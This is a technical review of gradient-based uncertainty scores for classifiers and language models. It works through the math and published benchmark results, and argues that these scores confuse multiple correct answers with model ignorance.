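# Gradient-based uncertainty scores and the assumption of a single correct answer

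## Background: gradients, two kinds of uncertainty, and how language models write answers

A gradient-based uncertainty score is a number used to rank a model's outputs by how uncertain the model is. It is computed at test time, after training, from the derivative of the model's output or loss. Users treat a high score as a warning that the output may be wrong. Such warnings matter for language models because their false statements are often as fluent as their true ones. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to give each answer a confidence score and replace answers that score below a threshold with "I do not know".

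*Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* points out that researchers first developed gradient scores for classification. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, and its designers usually assume that each input has exactly one correct label (the single-label assumption). A language model writes free text, and many questions have several correct answers.

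### Softmax, log-probability and the training gradient

A classifier with C labels ends in C real numbers, one per label, which practitioners call logits. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p that are positive and sum to one:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Suppose an image classifier produces the logits 2 for "dog", 1 for "horse" and 0 for "car". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The log-probability of a label is the natural logarithm of its probability, so it is −0.41 for "dog" and −2.41 for "car". A label with probability one has log-probability zero, and less likely labels have more negative values.

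Training raises the log-probability of the correct labels. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative log-probability of the correct label, averaged over many labelled examples. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to the model's weights, one number per weight. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, write the training step as

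θ' = θ − η ∇J(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, J for the loss and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The direction of the gradient fixes the direction of the update, and its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries, also called its norm) fixes how far the weights move.

For a softmax classifier, the first part of this gradient is the output residual e_y − p, where e_y is the one-hot vector with a 1 in the position of label y and 0 everywhere else. It comes from differentiating the log-probability of label y, z_y − log Σ_k exp(z_k), with respect to each logit z_j, which gives 1 − p_j if j = y and −p_j otherwise. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) has the same expression with the sign reversed because it differentiates the loss instead of the log-probability.

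In the example, the residual for "dog" is (0.335, −0.245, −0.090), with length 0.42. For "car" it is (−0.665, −0.245, 0.910), with length 1.15. Treating "car" as the right answer would push the logits almost three times as hard.

The chain rule carries the push back to the weights. If A is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, the parameter gradient is

∇ log p(y | x) = Aᵀ (e_y − p)

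The gradient's length depends on the residual and on how strongly the logits respond to small changes in the weights. The last layer's weight matrix multiplies a vector of activations h to produce the logits. The gradient with respect to that matrix alone has a length exactly equal to the length of the residual times the length of h.

### From training step to uncertainty score

Lee and AlRegib use the training update to measure how unfamiliar an input is to a model. Each setting of the weights is a point in a very large space, and a training step moves the model from one point to another. The step should be short if the model has already learned the input's features, and longer if the input is unfamiliar, because the weights would have to move further to represent it. At test time, the program computes the gradient and records its size without changing the weights.

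To check the intuition, they trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They computed gradients for new digits and for pictures from four other collections, including house numbers and photographs of everyday objects. The gradients were small for the digits and much larger for the other pictures, though the gap was clearer in some layers than in others. The loss values, by contrast, overlapped across the collections. This is encouraging, but photographs are very different from handwritten digits, and spotting a wrong answer to an ordinary question is probably harder.

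Wang and Ji (2024) give a more formal argument in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*. If a network is sufficiently flexible and has unlimited training data around an input, then under some regularity conditions the trained weights are optimal throughout that neighbourhood, and the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is zero at and near the input. Away from the training data, the gradient need not be zero. Wang and Ji concede that their assumptions might not always hold, and they consider only classification.

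The training gradient requires the correct label, which is unavailable at test time. Every score therefore needs a substitute, which differs from score to score. Averaging the gradients for all labels, weighted by the probability the model gives each label, does not work at all, although it is a natural choice.

### The score identity

The average in question is zero for every input and every setting of the weights. The proof takes two lines. The probabilities sum to one, so the derivative of their sum is zero:

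Σ_y p(y | x) = 1, hence Σ_y ∇p(y | x) = 0

The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇p = p ∇ log p, and substituting this yields

Σ_y p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x) = 0

Statisticians call the gradient of the log-probability "the score", which gives the identity its name. Here the word does not mean an uncertainty score. Reinforcement learning also relies heavily on this identity. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a teaching chapter on policy optimisation, proves it in the same way and calls it the "Expected Grad-Log-Prob lemma".

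The three-label example shows the cancellation. The first entries of the residuals for "dog", "horse" and "car" are 0.335, −0.665 and −0.665, which sum to zero when weighted by 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The same is true of the second entries and of the third. The averaged gradient would also be zero for an untrained network, so it carries no information about what a model has learned.

The lengths of the three residuals do not cancel, however. They are 0.42, 1.01 and 1.15, and their weighted average is 0.63. A usable score therefore has to be computed either by taking lengths before averaging or by choosing a particular label. The identity holds for any probability distribution that varies smoothly with the weights, including a language model's distribution over whole answers.

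### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A model can spread its probability over several answers for two different reasons, known as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could remove it. For example, *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave 6 as the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2. The correct digit is 5, and training on more material of this kind would correct the error.

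Aleatoric uncertainty is spread in the correct answers themselves, and more training data would not remove it. Shorinwa and colleagues give the example "What will the temperature be tomorrow?", which no number of past weather reports could answer with certainty. With language models, the spread more often comes from the question. As Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) explain in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, some predictions are uncertain because the question has multiple valid answers. For example, if asked to "Name a city in France", a model with perfect knowledge of French geography could reasonably divide its probability among dozens of correct names, such as Lyon and Nice.

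Researchers do not always follow these definitions. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the practices of physicists and machine-learning researchers, finds that most authors, but not all, tie aleatoric uncertainty to randomness and epistemic uncertainty to the state of one's knowledge. It also finds that in machine learning, epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about the model's weights after training. This narrower sense is the relevant one for a score computed from gradients with respect to the weights.

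The output probabilities do not show which kind of uncertainty is present. A model that gives 0.5 each to "Lyon" and "Nice" may have learned a lot about both cities, while a model that gives 0.5 each to "5" and "6" for the decimal digit has not learned which is correct. The probability vectors and output residuals are the same in both cases.

The classical way to isolate epistemic uncertainty is to compare several models. For instance, a Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single setting, so we can sample several settings and measure how much their predictions disagree. Xia and colleagues note that such methods are hard to apply to large language models, which have too many parameters. Much of the appeal of gradients is that they can avoid this difficulty. Wang and Ji's method works with one trained model and needs neither the original training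 data nor retraining.

### How a language model writes an answer

A language model is a softmax classifier that runs repeatedly to produce a free-form answer. Its labels are tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and the full list of tokens is its vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model computes one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The program chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

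The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. Its log-probability is therefore a sum:

log p(answer | prompt) = Σ_t log p(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)

The probability of an answer falls as the answer gets longer, even when the model assigns a high probability to every token. If each token has probability 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of about 0.35, and a fifty-token answer has a probability of about 0.005.

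Greedy decoding, one of two common ways to choose each token, always takes the most likely token, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same answer. That answer is not always the most likely one overall. For example, if the first token is "A" with probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, the greedy answer has probability 0.30. If "B" has probability 0.4 and its best continuation has probability 0.9, the answer starting with "B" has a higher probability, 0.36.

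Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so repeated runs can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how spread out those probabilities are, because the program divides the logits by it before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of zero.

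Evaluations of uncertainty methods often use both greedy and sampled answers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) normally scores the greedy answer and draws ten more at temperature 1 for the methods that need samples. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly uses one greedy answer and ten sampled ones. Generating the ten extra answers takes most of the computation in the sampling methods. Grünefeld and colleagues, by contrast, compute their gradient score with one forward and one backward pass through an unmodified model.

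The backward pass also limits who can compute these scores. To obtain a gradient, a program runs the model forward on the prompt and the answer, then applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, which requires the model's weights and internal activations. Xia and colleagues use the term "white-box" for models that expose internal information such as the full token probabilities, but token probabilities alone are not enough to compute a parameter gradient or a hidden-state gradient, which is the derivative with respect to the model's internal activations for a given input. In practice, the model's developer and anyone who works with downloadable weights can compute the scores, but a customer who receives only text through a commercial interface cannot.

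### Measuring whether a score works

A useful uncertainty score should be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many authors multiply the figure by 100.

In an example with five answers, two are wrong, with scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three are right, with scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Multiplying every score by a thousand would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores. That makes it suitable for gradient norms, which have no natural scale, but it also means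 that a high AUROC does not show that a score can be read as a probability of error.

The calculation needs questions whose answers someone can mark as right or wrong, and three sets of such questions recur in this literature. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts. Where the answer is the title of a Wikipedia article, Wikipedia's alternative names for it also count as correct. SciQ, introduced in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017), contains 13,679 science exam questions gathered from crowd workers, each with one correct answer and three wrong options. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories. Its questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, invite popular misconceptions, and each has a set of true and a set of false reference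 answers.

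## Choosing which label to score when the true one is unknown

Researchers working on image classifiers have tried replacing the unknown true label with the predicted label, artificial labels, all labels weighted equally, or all labels weighted by their predicted probability. This choice affects whether the score rises or falls when the model is unsure.

### The gradient in the last layer

The last layer allows an exact comparison because its gradient has a simple formula. If W is the layer's weight matrix, the logits are z = Wh, so a small change to the weight in row j and column i moves logit j in proportion to h_i and leaves the other logits alone. The chain rule multiplies h_i by entry j of the output residual e_y − p, so the whole gradient matrix is

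∇_W log p_y = (e_y − p) hᵀ

Its squared length is ‖e_y − p‖² ‖h‖², and expanding the squares in the residual gives

‖∇_W log p_y‖² = (1 − 2p_y + Σ_k p_k²) ‖h‖²

Suppose a classifier with four labels outputs p = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). The squared probabilities sum to 0.9412, so the squared length of the gradient for the first label is (1 − 1.94 + 0.9412)‖h‖², or 0.0012‖h‖². If each label instead has probability 0.25, the squares sum to 0.25 and every label gives 0.75‖h‖², which is 625 times as large for the same h.

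The formula contains only p and h, which the forward pass already computes. A score from the last layer therefore needs no backward pass, and it depends only on the output probabilities and the size of the activations.

### The predicted label

The simplest substitute for the true label is the one the classifier picks. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, computed

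score = ‖∇ log p_ŷ‖, where ŷ is the label with the highest probability.

They reasoned that a long gradient means the network would have to re-learn a lot even if its prediction were true, and called this "re-learning-stress". The program treats the predicted label ŷ as a constant when it differentiates, as if it were given from outside.

The experiment to test this idea used ten small convolutional networks, each trained on a different random split of the handwritten digits in EMNIST and tested on 200,000 further digits. The length of the gradient separated misclassified digits from correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 97.78 (out of 100, as in all the figures below). The highest softmax probability scored 97.82. Entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, scored 97.74. For handwritten letters, which the networks had never seen, the gradient scored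 slightly lower than the other two, with 87.27 against 87.62 for the highest softmax probability and 88.44 for entropy.

The last-layer formula makes this near-tie unsurprising. Measured by the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the entries, written ‖·‖₁), the gradient for the predicted label has length 2(1 − p_ŷ)‖h‖₁. This is twice one minus the highest probability, multiplied by the size of the activations. Oberdiek and colleagues used gradients from all the layers, which could have added information. A logistic regression on entropy and the gradient measurements from every layer did slightly better, reaching 89.34 on the letters.

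Scoring the predicted label also fails to detect confident mistakes. If the classifier assigns probability 0.97 to a wrong label, the score is still 0.0012‖h‖², while the gradient for the true label would have a squared length of 1.92‖h‖².

In object detection, one image can have several correct outputs, a difficulty that also arises with language models. A photograph of three pedestrians needs three boxes. If a program treats one predicted box as the only correct output, the loss counts the other two as mistakes, and following the gradient would make the model unlearn correct detections. In *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2021) therefore computed the loss only from the predicted boxes that indicate the same object as the chosen box. This works because nearby boxes with the same class are fairly easy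 to group.

### A deliberately wrong label

Lee and AlRegib used a label that no training example has. An ordinary label is a vector with a single 1, and their "confounding label" is any vector with no 1s or with several. The model would have to learn a new link between known features and a strange label even for a familiar image, but the gradient should still be shorter than for an unfamiliar image. The method saves computation because it needs one gradient per image instead of one for every class.

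In their main experiments, the confounding label was a vector of all 1s. They used it with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, so the gradient pushes every logit upwards. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), they distinguished test photographs from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC of 99.84, compared with 88.30 using the highest softmax probability.

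The comparison is uneven, however, because Lee and AlRegib fed the squared gradient lengths from the different layers into a second small network instead of using the length of the gradient as the score. They had trained that network on examples of both the familiar pictures and the unfamiliar ones it was supposed to flag. When Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, trained the same kind of detector with random noise in place of the unfamiliar pictures, its average AUROC on a larger benchmark was 78.27.

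### All labels equally

The method that Huang and colleagues proposed, GradNorm, needs no second network. It differentiates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the uniform distribution u and the model's output p. The uniform distribution gives every one of the C labels probability 1/C. This amounts to averaging the gradients for all the labels and taking the length of the average. The vectors e_y average to u, so the averaged gradient in the last layer is (u − p)hᵀ, and its L1 length is

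GradNorm = ‖h‖₁ Σ_k |1/C − p_k|

GradNorm therefore increases as the model becomes more confident, unlike the predicted-label score, which decreases. If the four labels have equal probability, u − p is zero and so is GradNorm. For p = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), it is 1.44‖h‖₁, close to the maximum of 1.5‖h‖₁, which it reaches when one label has probability one. Huang and colleagues intended this and treated a low value as a sign that an image was unfamiliar. They also plotted the predicted-label score and found the opposite trend, with much more overlap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images.

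The main test of GradNorm used a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and four collections of unfamiliar images. GradNorm's average AUROC was 86.31, against 79.29 for the highest softmax probability. Using the gradient of all the weights instead of only the last layer's lowered the average to 81.14. The two factors in the formula scored 74.65 (activations) and 81.66 (probabilities) when used alone, so multiplying them helped on this benchmark. The choice of norm mattered about as much, as the average fell to 79.00 with the ordinary Euclidean length.

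It is also possible to take the length for each label first and average the lengths equally:

UNGrad = (1/C) Σ_k ‖∇ log p_k‖

In the last layer, with the L1 norm, averaging equally over the labels removes the probabilities from the score. Each label contributes 2(1 − p_k)‖h‖₁, and because the probabilities sum to one, the average is always 2(1 − 1/C)‖h‖₁. With squared Euclidean lengths, the average is (1 − 2/C + Σ_k p_k²)‖h‖², which is larger for confident predictions. UNGrad can therefore rise with uncertainty only through the activations or earlier layers.

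### Labels weighted by their probability

The equal weights give the same importance to labels that the model has practically ruled out. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, instead weighted each length by the probability of its label:

ExGrad = Σ_k p_k ‖∇ log p_k‖

In the last layer, with the L1 norm, ExGrad equals 2‖h‖₁ Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k). The sum is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the model's distribution differ. It is 0.0588 for the confident prediction in the example and 0.75 for the even one, so ExGrad rises with uncertainty if the activations stay the same size.

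The length of each gradient must be taken before averaging over labels. Wang and Ji include in their comparisons a score called NEGrad, ‖Σ_k p_k ∇ log p_k‖, which averages the gradients first. By the score identity, NEGrad is exactly zero for every input and in every layer, so its AUROC should be 50. Yet Wang and Ji report values from 30 to 73, and Igoe and colleagues report averages of 72.5 and 74.1 for its square.

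These results cannot be measurements of the formula, and numerical noise is the most likely explanation. When large terms cancel, rounding errors leave a small remainder that tends to grow with the size of the terms, so it could still carry some information about the input. Alternatively, the programs may have also differentiated the weights p_k, which would give the gradient of the entropy. Neither team explains the discrepancy.

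There is a theoretical reason to prefer ExGrad's weights. One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to add small random noise to the network's weights and measure how much the output probabilities change. Wang and Ji show that a multiple of ExGrad is an upper bound on this change, measured by the KL divergence, when the noise is small. Their derivation stops at the first-order term, which the score identity makes zero. Continuing to the second order gives a more precise result. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every weight,

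expected KL divergence ≈ (σ²/2) Σ_k p_k ‖∇ log p_k‖²

The right-hand side is a constant times ExGrad with squared lengths. So a program can estimate how much the predictions of slightly altered networks would differ without running any of those networks.

### Square-root weights, layer weights and input noise

Wang and Ji worried that, with ExGrad's weights, a label with a very high probability could drown out the gradients of the others. Their own score, REGrad, uses square roots:

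REGrad = Σ_k √p_k ‖∇ log p_k‖²

Taking the square root raises the weight of a label with probability 0.01 to 0.1 but hardly changes the weight of one with probability 0.97. The weights then sum to more than one, about 1.28 for the confident prediction and 2 for the even one, which by itself makes the score somewhat larger when the probabilities are spread out.

The table gives each score's last-layer value in units of ‖h‖². It uses squared Euclidean lengths throughout so that the rows are comparable, although some of the original papers use other norms.

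| Score | Factor multiplying ‖h‖² | p = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | Four equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | 1 − 2p_ŷ + Σp² | 0.0012 | 0.75 |
| GradNorm | Σp² − 1/C | 0.69 | 0 |
| UNGrad | 1 − 2/C + Σp² | 1.44 | 0.75 |
| NEGrad | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ExGrad | 1 − Σp² | 0.059 | 0.75 |
| REGrad | Σ√p_k (1 − 2p_k + Σp²) | 0.58 | 1.50 |

Wang and Ji's full method, REGrad*, has two more parts. The first multiplies the gradient length in layer l by exp(λl), so that later layers count for more. With λ = 0.4, their setting for CIFAR-100, each layer gets about 1.5 times the weight of the one before it, and in a deep network the last ten layers carry 98% of the total weight. This fits with Huang and colleagues' finding that the last layer was the most useful.

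The second part reduces noise in the gradients. The program adds slight random noise to 100 copies of the image, averages each label's gradient over the original and the copies, and then computes the length of each average. Wang and Ji argue that gradients vanish around familiar inputs, which suggested to them that nearby images would be informative too.

### The image experiments

Wang and Ji trained four classifiers: small convolutional networks for MNIST digits and SVHN house numbers, ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and the much deeper ResNet-152 for CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. They tested how well each score distinguished the classifier's own test images from two other collections, a task called out-of-distribution detection. The other collections were characters from many alphabets and pictures of clothing for MNIST, the two CIFAR collections for SVHN, and SVHN and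 photographs of scenes for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. AUROC here measures how well a score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, instead of wrong answers from right ones.

The averages below combine AUROC with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the proportion of unfamiliar images in the test.

| Score | MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers | SVHN and CIFAR-100 classifiers |
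|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 25.12 | 28.90 |
| NEGrad | 54.20 | 39.20 |
| UNGrad | 63.68 | 56.93 |
| ExGrad | 91.86 | 81.02 |
| Entropy | 92.70 | 68.83 |
| REGrad* | 94.56 | 85.91 |

GradNorm looks far worse than guessing, in large part because Wang and Ji counted a high value as a sign of unfamiliarity, whereas Huang and colleagues designed the score to be high for familiar images. Reversing the order turns an AUROC of 10.73 into 89.27. Doing this for all eight pairs of collections gives GradNorm an average AUROC of about 85 for the first two classifiers and 78 for the other two, which is respectable but still below ExGrad's 93 and 83. The reversal would not always help. When Wang and Ji repeated the CIFAR tests with vision transformers, a different kind of network, GradNorm's AUROC was already between 53 and 73.

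The parts of REGrad* contributed unequally. For the CIFAR-100 classifier and house numbers, ExGrad's AUROC was 79.99. Square-root weights raised it to 81.43, layer weights to 87.32 and input noise to 88.06. Layer weights had a larger effect on UNGrad, raising its AUROC from 44.34 to 82.44 on the same images. In that network, at least, the choice of layers mattered more than the choice of labels. Wang and Ji chose λ and the noise level based on overall performance across their tasks, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

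### Whether gradients improve on the output probabilities

Igoe and colleagues asked whether gradients contribute anything that p and h do not, a question prompted by the last-layer formulas. In six pairings of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, ExGrad's average AUROC was 92.6 and GradNorm's was at most 90.6. The probability factors from the two formulas, used without gradients or activations, scored 93.3 and 93.5. On ImageNet the activations mattered, but the best method in the main comparison again used no gradients. It multiplied ‖h‖₁ by the "energy", log Σ exp(z_k), and scored 87.9, compared with 86.4 for GradNorm and 69.4 for ExGrad.

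ExGrad's poor result may come partly from a conflict between its two factors. Familiar images tend to have larger activations, which push the score up, and more confident predictions, which push it down. This conflict is probably not the full explanation, since performance also suffered when Igoe and colleagues reversed the probability factor before multiplying, a result they could not explain.

Igoe and colleagues also tested the idea that gradients indicate a need for new features. A network could fit one strange image by adjusting its output for that image alone, without learning anything general. They therefore added one training image from each class to the calculation, so that the gradient also reflected the known classes. If the signal came from feature learning, the gradient of the whole network should have worked better than that of the last layer. It worked worse, with an average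 AUROC of 78.7 against 92.5. They concluded that these methods work well because they combine activations with output probabilities, and that earlier gradient scores had used only information that is easy to get with less computation.

Wang and Ji accept that gradient scores often fail to beat simple output measures, but they argue that such measures mainly capture aleatoric uncertainty and that earlier methods used the gradients badly. Their results support this to some extent, since REGrad* beats entropy in both averages, by 1.9 and 17.1 points.

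Almost all of the larger gap, however, comes from the CIFAR-100 classifier. On the SVHN classifier, REGrad*'s AUROC is less than 1.5 points ahead of entropy's. On CIFAR-100, entropy scores 53.38 for house numbers and 42.28 for scenes, against 88.06 and 79.11 for REGrad*. Others have obtained much better results from output probabilities on CIFAR-100. Huang and colleagues report 72.56 for house numbers and 82.06 for cropped scenes using the highest softmax probability, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an average of 78.73 over six collections. These figures come from smaller networks and a slightly different measure. Even so, the output probabilities of Wang and Ji's ResNet-152 seem to have been unusually uninformative, and the 17-point lead probably overstates the usual benefit.

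GradNorm has often scored below the highest softmax probability in independent comparisons. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares nearly 40 detection methods on a common benchmark, with separate results for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data ("near") and more obviously different ones ("far"). On CIFAR-10, GradNorm scored 54.90 (near) and 57.55 (far), while the highest softmax probability scored 88.03 and 90.73. GradNorm also scored lower on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it scored lower on near images (72.96 against 76.02) but higher on far ones (90.25 against 85.23). GradNorm's performance also depends on the type of network. In the ImageNet tests in *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026), it scored 88.77 with one compact network, MobileNet-v2, and 54.81 with another, EfficientNet-b0, while the highest softmax probability stayed between 80 and 83.

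Some recent work measures sensitivity without using parameter gradients. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the total curvature was about seven times as high on similar but unfamiliar images as on familiar ones. Their detector approximates this curvature from the curvature of the energy with respect to the activations, which takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass. They report an average AUROC 1.63% higher than that of earlier methods. The calculation starts with the curvature of the energy with respect to the logits, which adds up to 1 − Σ_k p_k², the same probability factor as in ExGrad.

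Most of this evidence concerns strange images, not wrong answers to ordinary questions. Wang and Ji ran a closer test by sorting each classifier's predictions by uncertainty and measuring how accurate the more certain ones were. On their scale, where higher is better, REGrad* averaged 0.904, entropy 0.902 and ExGrad 0.897. On CIFAR-100, entropy scored slightly higher than REGrad*. Wang and Ji suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is a good predictor of errors, which leaves little room for improvement. Entropy was also much faster, taking about 3 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while REGrad* took 76.

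## Why the score stays high when several answers are correct

In Proposition 3.4, the main theoretical argument for gradient scores, Wang and Ji state that the parameter gradient is zero at and around any input the network has learned well. Their proof assumes that all training examples near such an input have the same label. If several answers are correct, the gradient for each stays nonzero, even when the model has nothing left to learn.

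### The proof for a single label

Wang and Ji consider an unlimited number of training examples in a small ball around an input x. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, a standard result in statistics, the plausible settings of the weights then cluster in a narrow bell curve around θ*, the setting that makes the training labels most probable. Derivatives are zero at a maximum, so the gradients for the individual examples sum to zero:

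Σ_Δx ∇ log p(y | x + Δx, θ*) = 0

Each Δx is the step from x to one training example. On its own, this equation allows long gradients that point in opposite directions and cancel. Wang and Ji rule this out by assuming that the examples in the ball "share the same label y".

With the label fixed, they approximate the gradient inside the small ball by a straight line:

∇ log p(y | x + Δx, θ*) ≈ ∇ log p(y | x, θ*) + M Δx

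where M is the matrix of derivatives of the gradient with respect to the input. The ball is symmetric, so the steps Δx cancel when summed over all the examples. What remains is the number of examples times the gradient at x, and since the total is zero, the gradient at x must be zero as well.

The last step, which extends the result to the neighbours of x, contains a gap. Wang and Ji reason that M must be zero because it is the derivative of a gradient that is zero. But a function can be zero at a point and still have a nonzero slope there, as f(x) = x does at 0. A simpler argument supports the conclusion. A sufficiently flexible network can bring the probability of y close to one throughout the ball, so the output residual e_y − p shrinks towards zero at every point in it. The gradient shrinks too, provided that the logits do not become ever more sensitive to the weights. It never reaches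 zero, because softmax cannot output exactly one with finite weights. This argument also needs the neighbours to share a label.

### Replacing the label with a distribution

Suppose instead that the examples near x have different labels, and that label y appears with frequency q(y). A collection of training texts might complete "A city in France is" with "Lyon" half the time and "Nice" the other half. Wang and Ji do not consider this case, but their first step still applies, and it gives

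Σ_y q(y) ∇ log p(y | x, θ*) = 0

The gradient has to be zero only on average over the correct answers. In the last layer, the gradient for answer y is (e_y − p)hᵀ and the average is (q − p)hᵀ, which is zero when the model's probabilities p match the true frequencies q. The gradient for answer y is then (e_y − q)hᵀ, which is zero only if q(y) = 1, meaning that y is the only correct answer. The gradient with respect to all the weights includes the last layer's part, so its norm is at least as large.

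In the example, the residual is (0.5, −0.5) for "Lyon" and (−0.5, 0.5) for "Nice". During training, texts with "Lyon" and texts with "Nice" change the weights in opposite directions, so over many texts the updates cancel out and the weights stay about the same. At test time, the program computes the gradient for only one of the two answers, and the length of that gradient suggests that the model still has a lot to learn.

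The same objection motivates *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty*. According to *SemGrad*, Papernotes' summary of the paper, parameter-gradient scores count randomness in the task as uncertainty in the model.

### Knowledge and guessing get the same score

The last-layer formula shows how large the problem is. Suppose a question has K equally good answers, and the model knows them all and gives each a probability of 1/K. Whichever answer it writes, the squared length of the output residual is

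‖e_y − p‖² = 1 − 2/K + K × (1/K²) = 1 − 1/K

The squared residual is 0.5 for two correct answers, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. Now suppose another question has only one correct answer, and the model is uncertain which of four candidates it is. It gives each a probability of 0.25, so the squared residual is again 0.75.

| Case | Model's probabilities | Squared residual for the answer given | Chance that the answer is wrong |
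|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, known | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two correct answers, both known | 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0 |
| Four correct answers, all known | 0.25 each | 0.75 | 0 |
| One correct answer, guessed from four candidates | 0.25 each | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One correct answer out of two, wrong one preferred | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 |

The score can do worse than random when some questions have several correct answers and others have only one. For example, a model might answer 100 questions with four correct answers each, know all four, and split its probability evenly among them. On another 100 questions with one correct answer each, it might split its probability evenly between two candidates and get 50 wrong. If the activations always have the same length, the score ranks answers by squared residual alone. The squared residual is 0.5 for every answer to the single-answer questions, right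 or wrong, and 0.75 for the 100 right answers to the other questions. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.17.

Computing the score from the model's probabilities with a different formula would not solve this. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) define epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence from the true distribution q to the model's distribution p, and prove that no function of p alone can determine it. For any p over K answers, the truth might be q = p, which makes the divergence zero. But the only correct answer might instead be the one with the lowest probability under p. That probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least log K, or 1.39 for four answers. Any function of p has the same value in both cases.

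*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a coin. A model may predict heads with probability 0.5 because it has learned that the coin is fair, or because it cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases.

Tomov and colleagues' proof covers only the output probabilities. A parameter gradient also depends on the activations and on how the earlier layers respond to changes in the weights, and these could carry additional information. An experiment in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) suggests that networks hold such information. The researchers trained a small language model of about 100 million parameters on artificial questions. Some questions had a randomly drawn answer that stayed fixed, so the model could memorise it. The others had a new randomly drawn answer each time they appeared.

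In the paper's examples, the model assigned about the same probability to two possible answers, whether or not the question had a settled answer. When the prompt included an answer, however, the model copied it if the question had a settled answer and ignored it otherwise. The model had therefore learned which questions had a settled answer, although its initial probabilities did not reveal this. Experiments are needed to determine whether the length of a gradient reflects the difference, and Proposition 3.4 gives no reason to expect that it does.

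### Confident errors

The last row of the table shows a confident mistake, which the score misses even when there is only one correct answer. The squared residual is 0.02 for the wrong answer the model writes, but 1.62 for the right one.

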